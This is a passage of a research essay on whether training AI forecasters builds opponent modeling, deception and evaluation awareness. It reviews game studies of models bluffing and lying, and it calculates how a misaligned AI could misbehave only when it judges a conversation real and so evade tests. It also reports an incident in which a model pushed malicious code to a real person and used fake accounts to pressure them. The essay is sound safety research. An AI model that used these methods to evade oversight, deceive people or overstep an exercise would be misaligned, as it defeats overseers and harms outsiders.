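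Overseers can use the same defense. Suppose a developer uses a random number generator to pick 10% of an AI system's conversations for review. A system that makes false promises in 20 different conversations has only a 12% chance that none of them is reviewed (0.9²⁰), however well it models the reviewers. If the system isn't trying to predict the reviewers, they would probably catch more by picking conversations that look suspicious, so a developer could do some of each. Many decisions can't be made at random, though, such as whether to shut down a model.

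### Hard cases

Most questions about people fall somewhere between predicting rain, which doesn't react to the forecast, and predicting a penalty kick, where each player tries to outguess the other. Where a question falls depends partly on whether the people being predicted can find out about the forecast, or about actions based on it, and whether the person using the forecast wants something those people would resist.

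The New York Times' *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025) reports that the agency has built a tool that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. Asking whether a president will call an early election is close to event forecasting, because the president will never see the answer and it probably won't affect the decision. Asking how the president would respond to a threat of sanctions is closer to modeling an opponent, because the president would be reacting to the analyst's own government and may have analysts trying to work out whether the threat is a bluff.

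The leader an AI models might also be the person asking it for advice. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo warns that AI could present leaders' own assumptions to them as objective analysis (Yarhi-Milo, *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, 2026). An AI adviser that has learned what a president likes to hear has a model of the president, even if every question it receives is about other countries.

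People sometimes read an ordinary-looking forecast of their behavior and act on it. In October 2025, users of the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket bet on which words people would say during a call about the finances of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company. The market was worth $84,000. At the end of the call, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, recited "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3" (Bloomberg, *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability*, 2025). Counting how often Armstrong had used each word before would have been a sensible way to forecast what he would say, but only until he looked at the bets.

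Predicting a regulator's response can be either predicting an event or modeling an opponent. A drug company that predicts what evidence the regulator will want can send a better application, which saves time for both. The company could use the same knowledge to work out which side effects the regulator is unlikely to check. If the regulator notices companies doing this, it can change its checks in response, which makes it an opponent.

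Each side in a negotiation models the other from the start, and how well they do this affects who gets more and can determine whether they reach a deal. Suppose a seller would accept $60 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $100. A buyer who can predict the seller's limit offers $61 and keeps $39 of the $40 they could have divided. But if neither knows the other's limit, the seller might hold out for $105 and make no sale.

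The most important case for the objection is the question of what an AI company will do if one of its models misbehaves. A journalist who predicts the answer is forecasting an event, since the company is unlikely to act differently because of the journalist's private guess, but a model that predicts it while deciding whether to misbehave is modeling an opponent. The wording and the correct answer could be identical in both cases, so developers can't use the question alone to separate harmless forecasting from dangerous forecasting.

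Overseers want some of their actions to be predictable. If a company will retrain any model it catches misbehaving, it benefits when its models know this, because the prospect may deter them. But it is worse off if they can also predict which conversations it will check.

### The case for AI that knows little about people

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that AI safety researchers should put more effort into systems that don't model people. Human models here include models of what people prefer or approve of and of how they think and behave. The paper's two main reasons are that human models make an AI system's work harder to check and its failures worse.

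Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of an AI system that designs a city's transit network. People inspect the design and approve it if it looks good. Suppose half of the system's designs are good and inspectors approve 90% of those. If the system knows nothing about inspectors, they might approve 10% of the bad designs, so 90% of the approved designs are good. If the system has learned what inspectors like, they might approve 60% of the bad designs, so only 60% of the approved designs are good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject. The student's score rises but becomes a less reliable measure of what the student knows.

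They admit the problem doesn't disappear without human models. If developers reject every system whose flaws they notice, they may end up with one whose flaws they can't notice. But they expect this pressure to be weaker because it applies only when developers replace a system, not every time the system produces a design.

This part of the argument applies less to event forecasting than to strategic advice. Forecasts are scored against outcomes, which are the kind of independent check that Kumar and Garrabrant want, even when the forecasts are about people. Long-range strategy still depends on human judgment.

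Their argument about failures applies to both. If a system ends up with a goal its developers didn't intend, a good psychological model of people would help it work out what mistakes they might make, which loopholes they might overlook and how they would respond to its actions. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they write. Human modelling may also be harder to police. Overseers who could look inside a system might be able to confirm that it is thinking about bridges and not about people, but they would need to make a much finer distinction to confirm that it is thinking about people only for good reasons.

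Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a bug that reversed the system's goal would be worse if the goal concerned human preferences than if it concerned solving puzzles. They add that a very detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer. Finally, they suggest that a system that predicts goal-directed people might develop goal-directed parts of its own, though they think human models add only a little to this risk.

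Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, proposed something similar. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a "genie", an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user, which understands objects and technology very well but can model minds only in a few approved, simple ways. "Behaviorist" refers to psychologists in the tradition of B. F. Skinner, who avoided talking about what goes on inside people's heads. Such an AI would be less able to deceive or manipulate its programmers, and Yudkowsky thinks it could still do some extremely important things.

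An AI restricted in how it models people would be difficult to build. It would need a reliable way to tell when it was modeling a person, or something that people partly affect, and the restriction would have to survive any changes the AI made to itself. People could instead approve each new subject before the AI thought about it, but if it asked about one a second, they would have 86,400 requests a day to check. Yudkowsky also says that most of the other problems of making such an AI safe would remain.

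Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the idea was too improbable to spend time on. He would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, unless the world was very well coordinated and every reasonable way to control AI had failed. He also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier, because a system that is safe only until it starts thinking about people already has something badly wrong with it, which will probably cause trouble in some other way.

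### What such an AI would give up

An AI forecaster that couldn't model people could still forecast earthquakes or how fast a new battery will wear out, but it would be little use for most of the questions people pay forecasters to answer. Even the 7% forecast for ending colds depended partly on whether people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness. Strategic advice depends almost entirely on judgments about how people will behave.

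Alignment may need human models as well. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) argues that training AI to do what people want requires studying people, including their biases and emotions. An AI system trained on the results would also learn about people. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that it is unclear how to make good use of a system without human models, or how to tell it what to do. They also point out that nearly everything contains information about people. For instance, a puzzle contains clues about its designer.

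Language models have already learned about people from text. They are first trained to predict the next word, which is easier with some idea of what the writer or a character knows. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews evidence that models trained this way can often work out what somebody falsely believes, though researchers dispute whether this amounts to theory of mind. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested training AI in computer-generated worlds instead of on human writing and video. Today's AI forecasters all start from language models, so following this suggestion would mean starting again with a different kind of AI.

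That weakens the case for avoiding human models altogether, but it doesn't show that further training on people is harmless. Training on novels and news might teach a model how people generally behave when someone deceives them, but not how a particular safety team investigates a suspicious log file.

Theory of mind also helps people and AI systems cooperate. Xie and colleagues cite a study in which a language model coordinated better with its partner in repeated games when researchers first asked it to predict the partner's move. *AI Deception* cites research in which a better understanding of people's mental states improved coordination but increased the risk of manipulation. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out how an AI might reason about minds during a conflict and says that cooperation shares much of that structure, differing mainly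 in how much weight each part gets. If so, training a system to understand its partners would probably also make it better at understanding its opponents.

Developers have more control over what an AI system knows about particular people. To forecast colds, a system has to know that people get tired of using nasal sprays, but not which conversations its developer plans to review next week.

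## What tests show about opponent modeling in language models

Early tests of theory of mind in language models used short stories. Keller and Eisenmann describe one in which a burglar asks where an expensive item is. GPT-4 consistently suggested pointing to the wrong room, while a GPT-3 model failed at even simple deceptions. But a model can pass such a test because its training data included many similar stories. According to *MINDGAMES* (2026), which tests language models in live games, models that pass scripted tests of false belief fail after minor changes to the story.

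Researchers have therefore turned to games in which the opponent reacts. These games can show that a model is able to predict or deceive an opponent, but they are worse at showing whether it is inclined to deceive, because many of them reward deception.

### Winning without understanding the opponent

In Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek game, a match lasts 50 rounds, and a player gains a point for each round won and loses one for each round lost. The opponents were programs that kept a running estimate of where the model would go next. The researchers could read this estimate, which they call the opponent's belief, and compare it with the model's guess about that belief.

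The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the best moves against a level-2 opponent. Its average score as seeker rose from −13.5 to +2.3, which means its win rate rose from about 37% of rounds to 52%. A version trained in a similar way also played better, but its stated estimates of how likely the opponent was to choose each place were less accurate than always answering 50%, and its reports of the opponent's beliefs were worse than a fixed guess.

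A model can win this way because the game has only two hiding places, so it can get the probability wrong and still choose correctly, like the goalkeeper who exaggerated. Better play therefore doesn't prove that a model understands its opponent.

A much stronger model, GPT-5.4, had a similar weakness. It chose the best move in 67% of 54 decisions when it relied on its own estimate of the opponent's belief, and in 96% when the researchers told it the true belief. GPT-5.4 was therefore much better at using information about an opponent than at inferring it. If other models are like this, overseers have a good reason to keep their plans secret, since a misaligned AI that could read the plans wouldn't have to infer them.

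### Poker players with notebooks

In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude play 20 sessions of 100 poker hands each. The players could keep written notes from one hand to the next in half the sessions, and they had a guide to poker strategy in half.

Players with notes developed detailed models of each other. One wrote, "He knows I'm tight so my bluffs will get through." Without notes, no player in any of the ten sessions got beyond the lowest level on the researchers' scale of theory of mind. Players in every condition sometimes bluffed, but only those with notes did so because they expected a particular opponent to fold. They did this in 18.2% of hands with the strategy guide and 11.6% without it.

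These figures probably overstate the contrast. AI raters judged theory of mind from the players' notes, so a player without notes had little chance to show any. The players also weren't very accurate about each other, since only 55% of their 56 descriptions of an opponent's habits pointed in the right direction, which is consistent with guessing. Stronger descriptions did tend to be about players who differed more from the rest of the table. But all the players were copies of one model, so there may have been little for them to learn about each other.

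Nobody told the players to deceive, but bluffing is a normal part of poker. So the study is better evidence that models can use predictions about a particular opponent to deceive than that they are inclined to deceive. It also suggests that, as a precaution, developers could control whether a model keeps notes and read any it writes.

### People and models in the same games

One extra instruction is sometimes enough to make a model consider its opponent. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared 2,099 language model runs with 251 people. "Mentalization" means using theory of mind to decide what to do.

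In one game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the employee. GPT-4.1 shirked 95% of the time and earned 0.37 points a round. When the researchers asked it to predict the employer's choice before each move, it earned 0.56, about the same as people (0.55). GPT-5 earned 0.53 without being asked to predict. A developer who had tested GPT-4.1 only with the ordinary instructions would have underestimated how well it could play.

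The extra instruction also helped DeepSeek and Gemini, although their predictions were no better than chance. DeepSeek was right about half the time and Gemini less than half. Making a prediction may have helped mainly by stopping the models from repeating one move, a habit that an adaptive opponent can easily exploit.

The researchers also used rock-paper-scissors, with opponents that reasoned at levels 0, 1 and 2. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. People did worse as their opponents reasoned more deeply, while GPT-5 did better. The comparison favors the model somewhat, because people had at most three seconds per move and GPT-5 received a written history of the game. Still, the results show that a 2025 model could adjust to how deeply an opponent was reasoning, at least in a simple game.

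GPT-5.4's trouble with beliefs in hide-and-seek doesn't necessarily contradict this, because Sohail and colleagues inferred GPT-5's beliefs from its moves, whereas Xie and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to state its beliefs as numbers. Other models have improved less. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima and Akiyama, 2025) found that a series of open models had improved at reading comprehension but not as much at theory of mind.

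### Lying to win a contract

The players in those two studies couldn't lie, but in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), lying was often the easiest way to win. Two AI agents bid for a client's contract in 50 invented scenarios, such as technology consulting. Each agent had a private description of its real abilities, costs and deadlines. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the agents said and couldn't check any of it. Another copy of GPT-4o saw everything and counted the false claims.

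After a session, an agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions. The researchers call this self-evolution, though it happened only once per run and didn't change the model itself. When nobody had mentioned deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing a deceptive claim rose from 64% to 78%. The other five models changed in the same direction.

However, the agents were already deceptive before any self-evolution, when all six models made at least one false claim in 84 to 94% of sessions. They mostly learned to lie more often and more successfully. Asking them to look for honest strategies reduced the share of turns containing deception to about 40%, but Gemini and Kimi made more false claims per session, about 5.3 compared with 3.7. Ying and colleagues interpret this increase as extra rhetorical effort, but they define the measure as a count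 of deceptive claims.

The agents lied without permission when lying would help them win, which is evidence that they are inclined to lie. It is weaker evidence about opponent modeling, because an agent can exaggerate its abilities without any idea what a particular client believes.

Training can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. The training rewarded models for how an audience acted after reading their text. Ordinary forecasting training, which uses past events, doesn't reward this, so these results give little reason to expect it to make a model more deceptive.

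### Predicting an enemy in a nuclear crisis

Meta's Cicero (2022) is an early example of an AI that combined prediction, planning and negotiation. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which players make alliances and often betray them. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites research on AI in Diplomacy as showing both impressive negotiation and a worrying tendency to deceive.

Payne's own experiment is unusual because it measured forecasts and deception in the same game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the enemy's next action, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

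Each action had a score on an escalation scale, up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Claude also used deception most methodically. When the stakes were low, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. Once the crisis turned nuclear, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. But Gemini, the worst forecaster, kept to its announcements least often overall, about half the time. Three models are too few to show whether better forecasters deceive more.

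Good predictions didn't always lead to victory. Claude won all six games without a deadline but only two of six with one, because GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive when time was running out. In one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 often failed to carry out its threats. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which a random accident in the game turned into all-out nuclear war.

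Overseers could make the same mistake as Gemini, because a model that has behaved well whenever little was at stake may behave differently when it is about to lose something permanently, such as its last chance to avoid retraining. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says that nobody is letting chatbots launch missiles, but that chatbots already advise human strategists. A chatbot that made Gemini's mistake could lead the strategists it advises to make it too.

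| Study | Evidence of ability | Evidence of inclination to deceive | Did deceiving pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Good play, but poor tracking of beliefs | None, since players couldn't lie | Only by being unpredictable |
| Lin and Hou | Bluffs aimed at particular opponents | Weak, since bluffing is part of poker | Yes |
| Sohail and colleagues | GPT-5 adjusted to each opponent's level | None, since players couldn't lie | Only by being unpredictable |
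| Ying and colleagues | More persuasive lies | Strong when lying pays | Yes, and nobody could check |
| Payne | Fairly accurate forecasts, with some serious failures | Moderate, in the role of a wartime leader | Often, at some cost in credibility |

In every study where models deceived, people had given them the goal of winning, and deception could help them win. So the studies show that models will often deceive for an assigned goal without being told to, but not that they have goals of their own that they would lie for.

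### Using theory of mind to catch liars

Detecting lies takes some of the same skills as lying. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to find the liars in Avalon, a game in which two of five players are secretly evil and try to sabotage the group's missions. The training data came from 225 games with dialogue written mostly by AI. The model learned to work out what each player believed and, for strong suspects, what that player wanted others to believe.

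It then had to name both evil players in 25 new games:

| Detector | Games solved out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained (best version) | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 12 |

With so few games, the difference between 18 and 16 could easily be luck. The results were less impressive on 20 games between people, where the best version solved 35%. The untrained model solved 20% with the same instructions and 40% with different ones. Saad and colleagues haven't tested the detector outside Avalon, so it isn't clear whether the detector would help overseers spot a model that lies about its work.

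They argue that the training doesn't teach models to lie, because all the reasoning is from the investigator's point of view. They accept that a model could learn to imitate the deceptive statements in the data. This would be easy to test by having the trained detector play an evil player, but they don't report trying it.

### Does training carry over?

No published study appears to have trained a model to forecast events and then measured its theory of mind or deception, although the objection to AI forecasting depends heavily on the result. No one seems to have tested the reverse either, by training a model on opponent modeling and then measuring how well it forecasts events.

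Training on forecasting or games can also improve performance on other tasks. Chandak and colleagues found that forecasting practice improved calibration on science questions. *FutureWorld* (2026) reports that training on yes-or-no questions also helped models answer multiple-choice and numerical questions about the future. In *SPIRAL* (2025), models that played competitive games against themselves became better at general reasoning, and *Stratagem* (2026) reports gains in mathematics and programming from a similar method.

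Skill against particular opponents seems to transfer less well. One of Xie and colleagues' models won 88% of rounds as seeker against a program that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones, but only 51% against a level-2 opponent and 41% against GPT-5.4. The researchers don't have matching results from before the training, so they can't tell how much the training helped against each opponent.

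*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on whether the two abilities are correlated. It tested eleven models on 475 simulated worlds in Freeciv, the strategy game that researchers also used to test causal forecasts. The models forecast events, ranked rival civilizations by traits such as aggression, and predicted the effects of changes to the game. Models that were good at forecasting events weren't consistently good at the other tasks. In the main setting, nine of the eleven predicted the size of the effects less accurately than they would have by assuming no effect.

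This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that forecasting and opponent modeling are one skill. Ranking the civilizations was hard even for an observer with privileged information, so poor results may be due to a lack of clues. The civilizations also don't try to avoid being predicted. And even if training one skill would improve the other, existing models that are good at one may not be good at the other.

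*Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015) describes an experiment on three-year-olds who had been unable to lie. Children who were taught about beliefs and other mental states began to deceive consistently, and the effect lasted more than a month. Children who were taught about physical concepts instead were less inclined to lie than the first group. If models were similar, the risk of deception would depend heavily on what they learned about. For example, practice at predicting earthquakes would be safer than practice at predicting people.

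Children are a poor guide to language models, however, and the link between understanding other minds and lying isn't simple even in children. *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) tested 97 children three times, about four months apart. Understanding that people want different things predicted later lying, but understanding that people can hold false beliefs did not.

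On this evidence, forecasting practice most likely improves an AI model's calibration about its opponents but teaches it little about what a particular opponent will do.

### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test this by giving copies of one model different training:

1. Train one copy to forecast past events.
2. Train another to predict and outplay opponents. Suitable games include hide-and-seek and Who's the Spy, which *GIFT* (2026) used for training. In that game, one player secretly has a different word from the others, and everyone has to describe their word without giving too much away.
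3. Train a third copy on mathematics for the same amount of computing time. This shows how much any extra training helps.
4. Test all three on new events and on opponents they have never met, including a simulated overseer who decides which conversations to check.
5. Test whether they can deceive when told to, and whether they do it when nobody tells them to. The second test needs one version where lying pays and one where it doesn't, and the models shouldn't be able to tell that it is a test.

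Suppose the copy trained on mathematics finds the best move against new opponents 62% of the time, the one trained on forecasting 65%, and the one trained on games 80%. Forecasting practice would then have improved the score by 3 percentage points, a sixth of the 18 points gained from practice against opponents.

| Result | What it would mean for the objection |
|---|---|
| Forecasting practice improves only forecasts | This kind of training doesn't build the dangerous abilities |
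| It also improves opponent modeling | The training does build them, and the size of the gain shows how much |
| It also makes the model lie more when nobody asks it to | The training affects what a model is inclined to do as well as what it can do |
| Practice against opponents improves forecasts, but not the reverse | Forecasting practice is fairly safe, but developers may be tempted to add games |

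The experiment could use a small model and little data. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a small open model that slightly outperformed Claude Opus 4.5 at forecasting after training on about 2,100 questions. Testing would take more care, because researchers would need about 1,100 independent trials per model to reliably detect a rise in lying from 20% to 25%. They would also need to repeat the training several times, because chance affects the result. When Saad and colleagues trained one version of their detector three times, the share of games it solved ranged from 24% to 56%.

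The choice of forecasting questions could also affect whether training makes a model better at predicting opponents. News questions are often about what politicians, judges and companies will do, so a forecaster trained on them practices predicting people as well as events. Researchers could train one forecaster on such questions and another on questions about weather, earthquakes and disease. If only the first got better at predicting opponents, developers could reduce the danger by choosing different questions, though the forecaster would be somewhat less useful.

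## Situational awareness and how it is measured

A test of whether a model lies is only informative if the model can't tell that it is a test. Whether it can tell depends on its situational awareness, which has several parts. Here they are for the customer-service system that pursues high ratings:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Facts about itself | It is a language model and can't remember earlier conversations |
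| Facts about training and deployment | Developers reward high ratings and review some conversations |
| The current date and events | It is December, and the company has just changed its refund policy |
| Recognition of the present context | This complaint looks like one a tester wrote |
| Use of all this in choosing actions | It makes no false promises in this conversation |

A model can have some of these without the others. It may have learned a great deal about how companies train AI but be unable to give today's date. Evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, is part of recognizing the present context. Researchers have studied it most closely because it affects how reliable safety tests are.

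A misaligned AI that couldn't recognize tests would have to behave the same way in tests and in real use, so it would either do no harm or be exposed by the tests. To pass the tests and still pursue its goal, it has to distinguish them from real use. Even then, it could be caught if overseers also review real conversations, since it can correctly identify a customer as real but wrongly predict that nobody is checking.

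### Asking models to spot a test

The Situational Awareness Dataset, an early measure from 2024, covers seven components of situational awareness. In one part, which several later studies have reused, a model classifies short texts as coming from a test or from real use. One text is a request for a lecture on the critical path method, a way of scheduling projects.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) uses whole transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The model reads each transcript and answers up to five questions, such as whether anyone would suffer if an answer in the transcript were subtly wrong. The transcript's score is the share of the model's answers that point to a test. The researchers choose the questions separately for each model because questions that work well on one can be almost useless on another.

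The study reports results as an AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat that company's older ones. The study doesn't include models from the second half of 2026, which would probably score higher if the trend has continued.

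Some of this may come from recognizing writing style. Every model rated real transcripts written by Claude as less test-like than those written by GPT or Gemini models, and the writer's identity explained 11% of the variation in scores on real transcripts. The scores also measure how well a model can identify tests when asked, not whether it would check for tests unprompted. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, but this assumes the model answers honestly, and a misaligned AI might pretend not to recognize a test.

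An AUROC of 0.89 would already be useful to a patient misaligned AI. Suppose the scores of tests and real conversations follow bell curves of equal width, and the AI misbehaves only when it thinks a conversation is real. It can then choose how cautious to be:

| Tests it recognizes | Real conversations it mistakes for tests | Chance that it misbehaves in at least one of 20 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 19% | 99% |
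| 95% | 46% | 64% |
| 99% | 72% | 18% |

The last column assumes that the model's mistakes are independent. The most cautious version can misbehave in only just over a quarter of real conversations, but it has an 82% chance of passing all 20 tests. Running 200 tests would give overseers an 87% chance of catching it. Tests that look more like real use would also help.

### What evaluation awareness grows with

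Larger models seem to be better at recognizing tests, but how much better depends on the measure. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined 15 open models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. It used linear probes, simple formulas that read information off a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from real ones. The strength of the signal followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in model size multiplied it by about the same factor.

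The law may be less general than it sounds. The researchers left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, reasoning that these models had probably seen some test data in training. They also kept only the best probe from any layer of each model. Larger models usually have more layers, and so more chances of a high score by luck.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models directly and found that size mattered less. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the AUROC by only about 0.07. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised it by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. The best model reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

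These models relied heavily on a prompt's format to tell tests from real requests. When a test could have casual wording and a real request could look like an exam question, the best score was 0.622, and one Gemma model fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is about as good as guessing.

Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness and found a significant correlation in only one of the 15 pairs. In that pair, models better at spotting tests were less affected by the framing of a harmful request (a correlation of −0.79). Models that were good at spotting tests in ordinary transcripts were no better than other models at spotting them when the format was misleading, and probes didn't detect a stronger signal of evaluation awareness inside them. A rising score on one measure therefore doesn't show that a model is becoming more aware in every sense.

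Telling models that they were in a test didn't have a distinct effect on their behavior either. They complied with harmful requests about 5 percentage points less often when the prompt mentioned a grader, and about 6 points less often when it said the situation was real. These small and medium-sized models may simply have become more careful when something seemed to be at stake.

The clues that models use also change with size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six open models to classify prompts and explain their answers. Another model sorted the explanations by type:

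| Type of clue | Example | Models under 5 billion parameters | Models near 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format or artificial details | Multiple-choice options, a made-up website | Over 90% | About 60% |
| Memory or reasoning about purpose | A familiar benchmark question, a request that only a tester would make | A few percent | About 35% |

A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so the researchers also measured how much each piece of the prompt influenced two models' answers. The most influential 5% of the text accounted for about 70% of the effect in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one. This fits the idea that larger models rely more on the prompt as a whole. It also suggests that overseers can't disguise tests from much larger models just by removing multiple-choice options and fake names.

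Models can register that a prompt looks like a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that probes separated test prompts from real ones in all six open models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 94% of each model's answers contained no sign of suspicion, and the strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which answers showed it. The probes may have partly picked up differences in style between the two sets of prompts. Still, overseers can't assume a model has failed to recognize a test just because it doesn't mention one.

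### The July incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. It submitted malicious code to a real person's software project, then created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. In 9 of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

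To find out whether other models would do the same, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put eight models through 100 simulated exercises:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
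| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Claude models released after Mythos 5 hardly ever attacked, and they were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this possibility unprompted in only 2% of runs, though it identified the purpose correctly 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards.

Anthropic may have trained the newer models to respect limits, or the models may have behaved well because they recognized that they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell which explains the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the cause.

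Some of the improvement is probably real, because test recognition could explain all of it only if the newer models recognized the test in nearly every run, whether or not they mentioned it. If a newer model never attacked when it recognized the test but otherwise attacked 60% of the time, as Mythos 5 did overall, it would have to recognize the test in 98% of runs to attack in only 1% of them, and in 99.5% to attack in only 0.3%.

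The models' reasoning supports the same conclusion. When the newer Claude models did not attack, their reasoning mostly described an attack as harmful or outside the task, whereas Mythos 5's mostly mentioned practical obstacles. This is weak evidence because a model that suspects it is being tested has an incentive to give principled reasons.

One way to separate the explanations is to change a model's suspicion that it is being tested and see whether its behavior changes. Results so far are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being in a test changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which doing so had little or no effect on open models' answers.

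Suspicion can also make a model behave worse if it decides that nothing around it is real. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack people it believed were real, although the attacks were still outside its instructions.

Mythos 5's belief that the target was fake seems to have been partly an excuse. The researchers replayed the July incident with up to 16 added pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The more of this information the model had, the more often it said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But even with all 16 pieces, it continued the attack in all 25 runs.

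### Whether knowing the news would help

The models in Singh and Chaudhary's study recognized tests from the wording of the prompt, from memory of benchmarks or by reasoning about why somebody would ask. None of these clues depends on world events, such as who won an election or whether a central bank cut interest rates. If much larger models also rely mainly on such clues, teaching them more about world events would add little to their ability to recognize tests. This is an inference, since the study covered only small models and didn't vary their knowledge of the world.

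The date is a likely exception. In 12% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave the year 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although Anthropic had released it in June 2026. This mistake could have led Mythos 5 to treat a real person as fake, and a model with more recent knowledge would have less reason to make it. The same knowledge would also help a misaligned AI notice that the news in a simulated world was invented or out of date.

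If forecasting practice improves a misaligned AI's calibration, the AI might also get better at estimating the probability that it is being tested, even if it learns nothing new about tests.

Facts about how companies test AI are more directly useful to a model than other news because they show what a test looks like. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites evidence that models that learned about evaluations in training may behave more safely even if they never mention a test. Forecasting questions about AI companies could therefore matter more than questions about elections.

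## Training forecasters on questions about AI companies and AI progress

Developers could train an AI forecaster on questions about the companies that build AI, such as when one will release its next model, what its new safety policy will require, or whether a regulator will act against it. To answer well, the model has to learn how AI developers think and behave, possibly including its own. The worry is that it will also use this knowledge in tasks unrelated to forecasting.

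### From a question to lasting knowledge

Here is how that could happen with an invented AI company called Orrin:

1. A training question asks whether Orrin will release its next model by March 1.
2. The forecaster reads news articles. They show that Orrin gives outside testers six weeks with each new model, and that it delayed two earlier releases when the testers found problems.
3. Orrin releases the model in April. Forecasts that took the testers seriously earn the highest rewards, so training strengthens the reasoning behind them.
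4. After many such questions, the forecaster expects six weeks of testing before any Orrin release, even when no article mentions it.
5. Orrin later turns the forecaster into a general assistant. During an unrelated task, with no news to read, the assistant works out that it is probably in its own six weeks of testing, and behaves more carefully.

The argument is weakest between steps 3 and 4. The forecaster is given the articles, so it can earn the reward by reading them well and has little need to remember them. The outcomes contain little information, since a yes-or-no answer is at most one bit. The answers to the 5,120 questions that Turtel and colleagues used therefore contain at most 640 bytes, about as much as a hundred words of text. A model could also retain something from the articles, but this kind of training doesn't reward it for reproducing them.

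Ordinary language-model training teaches facts more directly, because the model has to predict the text itself. Even then, the model may not be able to act on what it has learned. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German, but gave no examples of the chatbots' answers. They then asked the model to answer an English question as Pangolin would. They call what this task requires out-of-context reasoning, because the model has to use a fact that isn't in the prompt.

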